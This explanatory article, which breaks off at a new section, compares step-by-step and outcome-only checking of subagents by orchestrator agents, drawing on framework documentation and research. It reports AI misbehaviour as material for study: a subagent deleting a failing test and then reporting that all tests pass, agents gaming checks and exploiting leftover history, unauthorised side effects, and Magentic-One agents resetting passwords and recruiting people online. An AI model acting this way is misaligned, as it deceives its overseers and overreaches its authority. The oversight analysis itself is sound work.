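# Should orchestrator agents check subagents step by step or judge only outcomes?

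## What an orchestrator can see of its subagents' work

In orchestration, one AI agent, the orchestrator, splits a task, gives the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines what they return. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies now build it into their tools. Developers use it to search large code bases, compare documents, review code changes and write separate parts of a program at the same time.

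The designer of a multi-agent system has to decide how closely the orchestrator will supervise its subagents. With step checks, the orchestrator inspects each action a subagent takes. With outcome checks, it judges only the finished work. With selective checks, it inspects the work at chosen points, such as after an error or before an irreversible action. In every case, the orchestrator can judge only the information it receives, and by default it receives very little.

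An agent here is a large language model and the software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) counts tools, communication protocols and memory among the parts of that software. A tool is a function that the software runs at the model's request, such as one that reads a file, searches the web or executes a command.

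### How delegation works

An agent works in a loop. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes the loop in its own framework, and most others are similar. The software sends the task to the model, and the model replies, sometimes with requests for tool calls. The software executes those calls and sends back the results, and the model replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or when the agent reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and the last message becomes the agent's answer. A step is one action in this loop, such as a tool call or a file edit, together with the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one assignment.

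An agent that can delegate has an additional tool, which starts another agent with its own loop. For example, an orchestrator working on a software project with five broken parts might start five subagents, one for each part. Each subagent might then take 20 steps, opening files, editing code and running tests.

In the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building applications on Anthropic's Claude models, an ordinary subagent receives only the prompt that the orchestrator writes for it, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The prompt therefore has to include any file paths, error messages or earlier decisions that the subagent will need. The subagent starts with a fresh context window, which is the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. The window holds the subagent's own standing instructions, the prompt, the definitions of its tools and usually a file of general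 notes on the project, but not the orchestrator's conversation.

The subagent then works through its steps and writes a report as its final message. By default it runs in the background, so the orchestrator can keep working and receive the report in a later turn. When all five reports have arrived, the orchestrator combines them into one answer or assigns more work.

Designers deliberately give subagents separate context windows. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, gives two reasons: test logs, error traces and exploration notes bury the useful information in a conversation, and a model's performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. Codex subagents therefore return summaries instead of raw output. This is a problem for step-by-step checking, because an orchestrator that reads every step brings back the material that delegation had kept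 out of its context window.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes handoffs, in which a specialist agent takes over the conversation, from the use of agents as tools, in which a manager keeps control and calls specialists for bounded jobs. The question of how an orchestrator should supervise arises mainly in the second arrangement.

### Report, outcome and trajectory

An orchestrator could inspect three things. The report is what the subagent tells it. The outcome is what the work leaves behind, such as an answer, a file or a changed database. The trajectory is the record of how the subagent got there. If the assignment was to answer a question, the report and the outcome can be the same piece of text. In the repair project they are separate, because the edited files are the outcome and a message that the login page now works is only a report about them. People who talk about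 judging subagents "by results" often mean a system that reads the reports without checking the files.

Current frameworks also pass reports upward by default. Anthropic explains that in the Claude Agent SDK, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator. The same is true of a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. The software marks the output as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit, and it scans the message for text that imitates system instructions and flags what it finds. Neither measure tests whether the report is true. The software saves the full transcript in a separate file. The orchestrator can resume a subagent, with its history intact, to ask a follow-up question, but the answer is another report.

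OpenAI offers a similar arrangement in a beta feature for GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. A subagent's final answer goes straight to its parent. The orchestrator can create a subagent, send it a message, give it a further task, wait for news, interrupt it, or list the agents. The list shows each agent's status and last task message, but none of these actions lets the orchestrator see a subagent's trajectory. The orchestrator can therefore stop a subagent mid-task but has little information for deciding when to do so.

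LangChain, a widely used open-source framework, treats a subagent as a tool that returns the text of its last message. LangChain's *Subagents* warns that subagents commonly do the work but leave the findings out of that message, so the supervisor never receives them. It suggests reminding the subagent that the supervisor sees only the final output. Developers can also pass extra data to the supervisor alongside the message. In LangChain's ready-made supervisor, a setting determines whether a worker's full message history or only its last message, the default, is added to the shared record. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers the same last-message restriction as an optional filter, which UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes for conversations that pass from one agent to another.

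Some orchestrators see more than their subagents' final messages. In Microsoft's Magentic design, a manager agent maintains a context that the whole team shares, chooses which specialist acts next, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when the team stalls (Microsoft, 2026). A round can contain several steps, so this is closer supervision than waiting for a final message but less detailed than checking every step. By contrast, for jobs that need more agents than one conversation can coordinate, Anthropic recommends a workflow, a script that holds the plan and the intermediate results so that the model's context receives only the final answer.

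An orchestrator can usually inspect the outcome of a subagent's work even when it cannot see the trajectory. According to OpenAI, the coordinator and subagents in its Agents API, a service for running agents in longer sessions, share one set of files, and the coordinator can open any file a subagent has changed. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a different option in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, which can give a subagent its own copy of the project. The orchestrator or a person can then compare the copy with the original before accepting the changes but, as with shared files, someone has to do the checking.

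The people who run these systems often have access that the orchestrator lacks. A Codex user can open a subagent's thread while it is working. The Agents API saves each subagent's history, and OpenAI provides a way to trace a command to the agent that ran it, although the live stream of events is not a complete transcript. But in the GPT-6.2 beta, developers receive messages between agents only in encrypted form. A saved trajectory makes it possible to investigate later, but it doesn't help an orchestrator that has already accepted the work.

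### Who does the checking

The checker can be the orchestrator, a second agent with no other job, or an ordinary program such as a test suite, which runs the code and compares what it does with what it should do.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, compares seven agent systems and sorts their methods into self-checking, checking by a separate verifier, and gates that work cannot pass until it meets a condition. He ranks gates highest because an agent cannot ignore them. He also argues that a check is stronger when it examines the work in a different form. An agent that rereads its own code tends to repeat its own misreading, while a test run or a screenshot of the finished page gives it new information. This is a practitioner's argument from comparing designs, and he ran no experiment to test the ranking. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* similarly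 lists among Claude's known weaknesses a tendency to prefer its own findings when asked to verify them.

That is a reason to use a separate checker, but a separate agent's judgment may not be independent. In OpenAI's beta, all the subagents run on the same model as the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with similar underlying models can share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. An orchestrator may find a subagent's mistaken reasoning persuasive because it would have reasoned the same way.

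A program can check work without sympathy, and a developer can run one at the start or end of a task. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, where a lead agent coordinates several "teammates", a developer can attach a script that runs whenever a teammate marks a task as complete. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the script can refuse the completion and send the teammate feedback. If the script runs the test suite, it checks the outcome of the task.

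For step checks, Roman and Roman provide hooks, pieces of code that intercept each tool call before it runs. One hook blocks commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, another uses a separate language model to judge whether the command is safe, and a third refers the decision to the user. The first refusal stops the call. In Codex, some individual actions also need the user's approval. According to the setup page of OpenAI's *Subagents*, a subagent's request for approval appears on the user's screen, and if no user is available, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent.

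An approval step does not guarantee that anyone checks the work. A Claude Code teammate in planning mode can only read files until it has sent the lead a plan for approval. Anthropic notes that the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it.

### Checking a run and rewarding a model

Supervision can also refer to part of a model's training, which is easy to confuse with checking subagents during a run. When an orchestrator checks a run, it may reject a result, restore a file or send the subagent back to try again, but the model doesn't change. During training, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model so that it behaves more often in the ways that scored well. These scores can also apply to single steps or to final results, and the models that produce them are called process reward models and outcome reward models, respectively.

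A company can choose separately how to train its agents and how to check them at work. It could train them only on final results and then check every step in use, or do the reverse. Evidence about one choice does not settle the other, because step scores might teach an agent good habits but arrive too late, or be wrong too often, to stop a bad command in a live system.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, finds that Agent Swarm, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, is the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained to coordinate subagents. The companies behind Codex and Claude Code describe how delegation works in use but don't disclose whether they train their models to coordinate. Their documentation is therefore good evidence of what an orchestrator sees at work, but not of what its training rewarded.

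Zhang also proposes a wider record than the trajectory, an "orchestration trace" that covers the whole team. It includes the orchestrator's decisions about when to start a subagent, which one to give a task, how to combine the answers and when to stop. This record helps with credit assignment, which means working out which agent or step deserves credit or blame for a result. If the repaired project fails, the fault may lie in one subagent's edit, a vague assignment, or the way the orchestrator combined the five parts.

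### One deleted test

Suppose four of the five subagents repair their parts properly. The fifth has to fix the code that calculates invoices, where one test fails. It edits the code several times, but the test still fails. Late in its 20 steps, it deletes the test. It then runs the remaining tests, which all pass, and reports that it has fixed the invoice code and that all tests pass.

An orchestrator that reads only its subagents' reports sees five successes and has no reason to doubt the fifth, whose statement about the tests is literally true. Researchers use the term upward deception when a subordinate agent hides a failure from whoever gave it the task, or invents a result. A subagent that had made an honest mistake and believed its repair was sound could write the same report.

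Whether an outcome check helps depends on what the orchestrator examines. Running the project's test suite gives the wrong answer here, because the test that would have failed is gone. Comparing the files before and after the work reveals the missing test. Running the original tests from a copy that the subagents could not alter also exposes the problem, since the invoice test then fails as it did at the start. Both are still outcome checks, because neither requires any knowledge of the steps. Programmers sometimes delete tests for good reasons, though, and the file comparison does not show whether that happened here.

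With step-by-step checks, the orchestrator can see the deletion as it happens. If it sees the command before it runs, it can refuse it. If it sees the command just afterwards, it can restore the file while the subagent still has steps left for a real repair. But the orchestrator has to understand what each step does. A rule against deleting test files would catch this command, but the subagent could have achieved the same effect by editing the test to always pass, which would look like any other edit. Someone who reads the whole trajectory at the end would see both the deletion and the failed repairs that explain it, but only after the subagent has finished.

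How well selective checks work depends on what triggers them. A checker arrives in time if the system calls it whenever a subagent deletes a file or the same test fails several times in a row. If the system calls it only when a subagent tries to use the network or publish the code, the deletion goes through unchecked.

These differences remain when a second agent or a program does the checking. A reviewing agent that receives only the report knows no more than the orchestrator did. A program that runs whatever tests it finds in the project folder lets the work through, but one with its own protected copy of the tests stops it. If all five subagents share one folder, the deletion also changes the test results that the other four see, and an orchestrator that later notices the missing file needs a record of commands to find out which subagent removed it. If each subagent has its own copy of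 the project, the test is missing from only one copy.

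## The case for judging only outcomes

An orchestrator could catch the deleted test by reading all 20 of the subagent's steps, or by running a protected copy of the original tests on the finished code. People who favour outcome checks would run the tests. They think an orchestrator should state exactly what result it needs, leave the method to the subagent, and spend its effort checking the result well.

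### Subagents as tools

When a program calls a function, it uses the returned value without inspecting each line of code that produced it. Some orchestrators treat subagents the same way. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one that can only delegate a subtask or finish and give its answer. For each subtask, the orchestrator writes an instruction, selects the relevant context and tools, and picks a model to run the new subagent. The subagent returns a short summary of its result, any useful files, and error messages if it failed.

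Because this orchestrator relies only on what the subagents return, developers can change how the subagents work without changing the orchestrator. Ruan and colleagues tried two subagent designs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a Linux computer. One design solved 29% of the tasks alone and 49% under the orchestrator, while the other rose from 34% to 44%.

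Treating subagents as tools also keeps the orchestrator's context window free for planning. Ruan and colleagues varied how much of the orchestrator's own history its subagents received. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the system scored 96% when it passed on only the relevant history, 86% when it passed on none and 84% when it passed on everything. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies a smaller gap, of 46 correct answers against 42 for each alternative. This is modest evidence that irrelevant material hurts performance, but it concerns the information subagents receive, and they didn't test an orchestrator that reads every subagent step.

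When a subagent finishes in this system, a separate reviewer model reads through its steps and summarises the main points. This keeps the full trajectory out of the orchestrator's context, but the system still uses compute to read it.

### Different routes to the same result

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took". If an agent says that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should look for the reservation in the database. The company found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated.

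Anthropic had given similar advice in June 2025, in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. For long workflows, it suggested checking at a few points where specific changes should have happened, instead of validating every step.

Both articles are about evaluations, in which developers test agents on tasks with known answers. τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, works this way. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the benchmark's designers run a reference sequence of tool calls to produce a target state, and an agent passes if it leaves the system in an equivalent state by any route. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises evaluators that instead compare the agent's steps with a single reference path, because they penalise legitimate exploration. An orchestrator in live use rarely has a reference path or a target state, but a step checker with a fixed idea of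 the right method would also penalise legitimate exploration. The criticism applies less to a checker that judges each step on its merits, provided it can recognise a good step it has never seen before.

Outcome checks can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in τ2-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, whose faults included a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. An outcome check leaves an agent free to choose its method only if the check describes the desired result properly.

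### Testing results by machine

For some work, a program can test the result more reliably than anyone can judge the steps that led to it. SWE-bench Verified gives agents reported problems from real software projects and then runs each project's test suite. A solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, and the agent's explanation of its work has no effect on the result. A step checker would have to decide whether each search and edit was sensible. It may also have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, which, as *GroundEval* (2026) points out, does not always faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

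Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large project that relied on this kind of testing. Sixteen agents worked in parallel, with no human actively intervening, on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model costs, they had written 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. But Carlini warned that the verifier checking the agents' work must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem", as quoted in the news article *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*.

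Mathematics has an even stricter test, because proof checkers such as Lean verify every inference mechanically. This is how Anthropic could trust the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents wrote in 2026. But *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when a language model also writes the statements to prove, the checker can't confirm that those statements mean what the user intended or cover every case.

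### Managers and workers in reinforcement learning

The idea that a manager should set goals and leave the means to others is much older than language models. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) proposed a hierarchy of learners modelled on a feudal estate and tested it in a maze. One manager was responsible for the whole maze, the managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to the level that moved through the maze. A manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within its current area.

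Dayan and Hinton set two rules. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards a subordinate if and only if it reaches the subgoal it was given, whether or not the result helps with the manager's own task. Subordinates can therefore learn useful skills while the managers are still giving bad orders. Under "information hiding", a manager sees only as much detail as it needs to choose between orders, not what choices its subordinates made to carry them out. It does need to know when a task counts as done and roughly what resources it used.

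In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system started more slowly than an ordinary learner but then reached the goal much faster. The same thing happened after the researchers moved the goal. They had done little to tune either system and advised care in interpreting the results. More seriously, they noted that what happens next may depend on details the manager can't see, which can make the manager's problem insoluble. An orchestrator that sees only final results could have the same problem.

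Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the idea with neural networks. Their Manager produces a goal, *g*, which is a direction of change in its internal representation of the situation, *s*. The Worker chooses the actions. At each time *t*, the Worker receives a reward for how closely recent changes matched the goals it had been following:

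*reward(t)* = (1/*c*) × the sum, for *i* from 1 to *c*, of cos(*s(t)* − *s(t−i)*, *g(t−i)*)

Here *c* is the number of time steps the Manager looks ahead, which was 10 in the experiments, and cos measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1. The formula doesn't include the Worker's actions, and the Manager learns only from the score in the environment. On several Atari games and memory tasks, this system did better than a standard network with no hierarchy, especially where rewards came long after the actions that earned them.

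Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed the original rules by letting the Worker also receive the environment's reward. Their Worker gets feedback on its progress at every time step, rather than only when the result is finished, but it gets no feedback on its technique. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to several workers acting at once, with a manager that sets each worker's goal by defining its reward.

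*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents FeUdal Networks as a possible template for orchestrators that learn to delegate, because the Manager learns to pick good subgoals without mastering the Worker's actions. The paper also notes that hierarchical reinforcement learning has no explicit way to handle a subordinate's failure. All of these results are about training, as is the use of outcome rewards for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show that an orchestrator can safely ignore a subagent's steps during a live run.

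### ODSA and the verifier that sees only the answer

Some designers hide an agent's reasoning from the checker so that the checker isn't swayed by a persuasive mistake. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature in which the developer writes a rubric for the finished work and a separate grader scores the work against it. The grader has its own context window and, as Anthropic explains elsewhere, can't see the agent's reasoning. The grader's comments go back to the agent, which tries again.

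Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, tested a system with a similar verifier. ODSA stands for Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation. It doesn't divide a problem into parts. Each worker attempts the whole problem, and the orchestrator decides what to try next and when to stop. A run goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the problem but doesn't try to solve it. It starts several workers and suggests a different approach to each. The workers are stateless, which means that each is a fresh call to the model and sees only the problem and its own instruction.
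2. Each worker's solution joins a numbered list. For a programming problem, the solution is the program. For a short-answer question, it is the answer with a summary of the steps behind it.
3. If the solutions conflict, the orchestrator can send several of them to a "comparer", which works through the problem and writes a new solution.
4. The orchestrator proposes one solution as final. A verifier then receives the problem and the bare answer or program, with instructions to assume that it is wrong and look for the reason.
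5. If the verifier can't refute the solution, ODSA returns it. If the verifier disagrees, it must supply its own solution, which joins the list, and the run continues.

The orchestrator has a budget of 20 worker calls, which resets to 20 after each dispute. Meng and Zhang allow up to five proposals and accept the fifth without a check, so that an over-critical verifier cannot prolong a run forever.

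They tested ODSA with three models on 50 expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 50 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and ran each test three times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | HLE, one attempt | HLE, ODSA | HLE, ODSA without the verifier | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, ODSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.7 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
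| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 |

ODSA beat a single attempt in every case, but it cost 9 to 22 times as much. Its lead was smaller over methods with the same budget. On average, it gained 9.0 percentage points over a single attempt, compared with 7.4 for a simpler method that samples several solutions and asks the model to write a new one from them.

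It's also unclear how much the verifier contributed. Without it, two models did slightly worse and Gemma did slightly better, and most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The comparer wrote between 49% and 77% of the final answers on HLE, and the verifier at most 12%. On those questions the comparer reads the summarised steps, which is why the orchestrator is instructed to trust a comparison over a verifier's objection. ODSA shows that a system can perform well when its last check ignores the steps behind an answer, but not that the check improves performance. The verifier also lacked the main advantage of outcome checking, since it could read a program but not run it.

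### Good results with bad side effects

The main objection to judging only outcomes is that an agent may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or finish the task but damage something else along the way.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the second problem with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. They ran 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their makers have since replaced. One task asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has achieved the goal but made a change nobody asked for.

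The models met the goal in 89% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure is somewhat inflated because some requests were deliberately ambiguous. In those cases the agent should have asked a question and changed nothing, but the scoring counted the goal as met whatever it did. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, and an orchestrator that checked only for the requested result would have accepted them all.

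Supporters of outcome checks can reply that these checks covered too little of the outcome. An outcome includes everything the agent changed, so the checker should examine all of it, as the file comparison does in the invoice repair. It could also run hidden tests. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents can run public tests while the scorer withholds others. On tasks that change a simulated system, the scorer also checks whether the agent made the same change twice and whether it truthfully reported what happened.

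SABench itself uses a log of changes. Its scoring program extracts every successful change from the record of tool calls, replays the changes on a copy of the starting state, and compares them with the authorised list, all without using a language model. This blurs the line between checking steps and judging outcomes, because the log is part of the trajectory. But the program can run after the agent has finished, and it ignores the agent's reasoning, its failed attempts and anything it read but didn't change, so an agent that opened a confidential file for no good reason would still pass.

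In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared two judges with the same underlying model and the same list of harms. One read the trajectory and the agent's final message. The other saw neither, and judged the outcome by inspecting the files, settings and other data that the agent left behind. Across 127 cases of real harm in which both judges gave a verdict, the outcome judge caught 78% and the trajectory judge caught 60%. Together they caught 86%.

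The final state was much more useful for detecting harm in some settings than in others. In web browser tasks, where a record of clicks shows little about their effects, the state judge caught 95% of the harms and the trajectory judge caught 23%. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of general computer use, the trajectory judge caught slightly more harms, 67% against 64%, and raised fewer false alarms, on 6 of 86 harmless runs against 14.

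Ten harms were visible only to the judge that read the trajectory. In eight of them, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left its environment unchanged, so a wider search of the final state would not have helped. The state judge also missed a case where an agent erased documents, because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A checker needs a record of the starting state to catch that kind of damage.

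### The conditions for relying on outcomes

The case for outcome checks depends on having a checkable result. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator delegates a task only if it has a precise way to verify the result. Otherwise, it divides the task further until each part can be verified with an available test. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a similar system, VeriMAP, whose planning agent writes a check for each subtask, partly in Python code, when it makes the plan. The checks test each output separately, so they can miss that a subagent used information another subagent had since changed.

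Open-ended research is harder to divide this way. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that the facts it should match keep changing. In other tasks, the method is part of what the user needs. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund was processed and that the agent called the tool that verifies the customer's identity. The refund record alone wouldn't show whether the agent had made that call.

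The subagent must also have no influence over the checker. A subagent with write access to the tests can change the verdict, and some agents game outcome checks deliberately. A subtler problem is that a subagent's account of its work can persuade the checker. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's harmful actions the same and varied the wording of its task, including how much commentary the task called for. The judge that read the trajectory caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs when the task called for a statement of compliance, and in 1 of 6 when the task also described the work as authorised. The judge that saw only the final state caught it every time. With so few runs, the drop could be chance, but it fits the argument for keeping the agent's account away from the checker.

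Anthropic nevertheless doesn't trust evaluation scores until someone has looked at the details and read some of the transcripts to find out whether the outcome checks work. In some internal tests, Claude had gained an unfair advantage by examining the project history left over from earlier attempts.

Finally, the orchestrator must be able to undo whatever it rejects. According to InfoQ (2026), each agent in Carlini's compiler project ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, and shared its code through Git, which keeps earlier versions. A developer could easily discard a bad change. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on sending an email, making a financial trade or deleting a database than on reversible tasks such as drafting an email. If a subagent sends a customer the wrong email, an orchestrator that checks only outcomes will find the mistake after the customer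 has received it.

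## The case for checking every step

An orchestrator that reads a subagent's email before it goes out can stop a bad one from reaching the customer. Supporters of step checks also argue that an early mistake spoils the work that follows, and that some results are too hard to judge on their own.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) make the general case for supervising a system's reasoning rather than only its results. They worked at Ought, a research organisation that was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. They describe a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. At the other, people divide the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. They expected most real systems to fall in between. They wrote mainly about building and training AI systems,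 but much of their argument also applies to an orchestrator supervising a live run.

### Mistakes that spread

Work often comes in stages that each use the result of the one before, so an early mistake can ruin what follows. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) describes this risk in drug discovery, where researchers choose a protein involved in a disease, look for molecules that bind to it, and then refine the best ones. If an agent picks a variant of the protein that has nothing to do with the disease, all the later calculations are worthless, and they may have taken hours of computing time.

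In work like this, even a low error rate can ruin most attempts. Suppose that a subagent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, that its mistakes are independent, and that any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If a checker catches a fraction *c* of the mistakes and has them fixed on the spot, the chance of a good result after *n* steps is:

(1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

With 20 steps and a 5% error rate per step, the subagent succeeds 36% of the time without a checker. A step checker that catches four in five mistakes raises this to 82%. A perfect outcome check would reject every bad result, but the orchestrator would have to start again after each rejection. It would need about 2.8 attempts on average to get a good result, compared with 1.2 if it also checked each step.

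This calculation assumes that mistakes persist until a checker finds them, but agents often correct themselves, for example when a failed test shows that an edit was wrong. It also assumes that the checker never rejects a good step and can recognise a mistake as soon as it happens. The wrong protein might look like a sensible choice until later results contradict it. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far mistakes spread and how early a checker can spot them.

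### Actions that can't be undone

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system whose agents browse the web and run code. During development, a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In other runs, agents tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, in one case, drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them.

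Fourney and colleagues want agents to know whether an action is easy to reverse, hard to reverse or permanent, and to pause for human input before a costly or irreversible one. An outcome check comes too late to prevent such an action. This argument holds only if the subagent can do lasting damage and a checker can recognise the danger from the requested action alone. Developers can sometimes remove the danger instead, as Carlini did by running each agent in the compiler project in its own container.

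Taken alone, this argument supports checking before each dangerous action, not before every action. Supporters of closer checking can reply that it's hard to list the dangerous actions in advance. The login attempts were each harmless, but together they got the account suspended. An agent can also write harmful commands to a file and then run the file with a command that looks harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's checker therefore evaluates the file's contents as well as the command that runs it.

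### Results that the checker can't judge

Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, rather than because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun use this example to show that people often trust a result because of the process that produced it. They want AI to help with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where evidence about outcomes is hard or impossible to get.

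In one of their examples, a subagent reviews medical studies to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. If the subagent answers "yes", the orchestrator can't tell from the answer whether it is right. But the orchestrator can check whether each study addressed the question, involved people similar to that person, and was a randomised trial with a low risk of bias.

Some results only appear easy to judge. Stuhlmüller and Byun warn that measures of success don't fully separate good results from those that seem good. They expect that a capable system trained on such a measure will eventually corrupt it, if that is easier than doing the work. The deleted invoice test is a small example of this problem.

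This argument works only if the task divides into short parts that make sense on their own, and if good parts combine into a good result. Stuhlmüller and Byun call dividing the task the fundamental problem in building such systems. Even when each part looks good, the result can be poor. A review might correctly assess every study it found but miss the most important ones because of poorly chosen search terms, which could have looked reasonable to a checker. Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems optimised as a whole had beaten more structured ones.

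### The progress ledger in Magentic-One

Magentic-One used 2024 models, but it is still a clear example of an orchestrator that supervises closely. The orchestrator directs four agents, which operate a web browser, read files, write code and run it. It begins with a "task ledger" that lists the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It then adds a plan. At every turn after that, it fills in a "progress ledger" by answering five questions:

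1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. While the count is two or less, the orchestrator gives the next instruction as usual. Once the count passes two, it stops to consider what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start over. This threshold allows the agents a little time to recover from small errors before the orchestrator intervenes.

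The orchestrator supervises some agents more closely than others. The browser agent usually takes one action per request, such as clicking a link, and returns a screenshot and a description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but relies on the caller to do it and describe what happened. The coding agent writes a whole program in one turn.

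When Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with a simpler one that had no ledgers, performance on GAIA fell by 31%. But the simpler version also made no plans and gave the agents no explicit instructions, so progress checks may account for only part of the difference. The researchers also had GPT-4o label the problems in the system's logs. The most common was agents persisting with actions that weren't working, which the progress ledger was supposed to detect. The next was the system marking tasks as complete without verifying them properly. That is less surprising, because none of the five questions covers whether the last action was correct.

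Microsoft still offers the design in its Agent Framework. Developers can limit the number of stalled rounds and restarts, and can have a person review the plan before work begins and after a stall. Microsoft cautions that the design is untested outside the original system.

A ledger can also have stricter rules for what agents write in it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which each entry has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status, and a program checks that the entries are complete and consistent. The paper argues that this prevents agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. The program can detect that a task has no owner, but an entry can be complete and consistent and still be false.

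### Mozi's supervisor and its restricted workers

For a complex request, the supervisor in Mozi writes a short plan with a limited number of items. It then repeats the following loop:

1. A worker agent carries out the next item, using the results of the earlier ones.
2. The supervisor compares the completed work with the original request and the rest of the plan.
3. The supervisor continues, rewrites the remaining items, or stops because it has enough information to answer.

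Cao and colleagues call each item a step, but a worker may make many tool calls to complete one, so the supervisor reviews each assignment rather than each action. It does this itself when prompted to reflect, without a separate critic.

Mozi uses ordinary code to control individual actions. In its strict mode, the software gives each worker only the tools for its role, so a worker that searches the literature can't start a compute-heavy simulation. Other code checks the data that passes between stages, for example by confirming that a protein file has no missing pieces before a simulation uses it.

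Human experts can also correct the work or return to an earlier state at set points. In a run on Parkinson's disease, the system flagged a risk of heart and liver damage in its five leading candidate molecules. The user told it to remove these risks in the final stage, and it found another molecule with better predicted safety. The example shows how a check between stages can redirect the work, but nobody had tested the new molecule in a laboratory, so the check may not have led to a better drug.

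Cao and colleagues compared Mozi with Biomni, another biomedical agent, using the same underlying models. With the larger model, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right and Biomni got 20. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 and Biomni got 23. The researchers acknowledge that these scores combine the model's own knowledge, the reliability of the tools and the quality of the orchestration, so they don't show how much supervision helped. They write in their summary that the design completely mitigates the accumulation of errors, but they also report that workers sometimes repeated a failed tool call in a loop or invented parameters for a tool.

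### Approving a plan before any action

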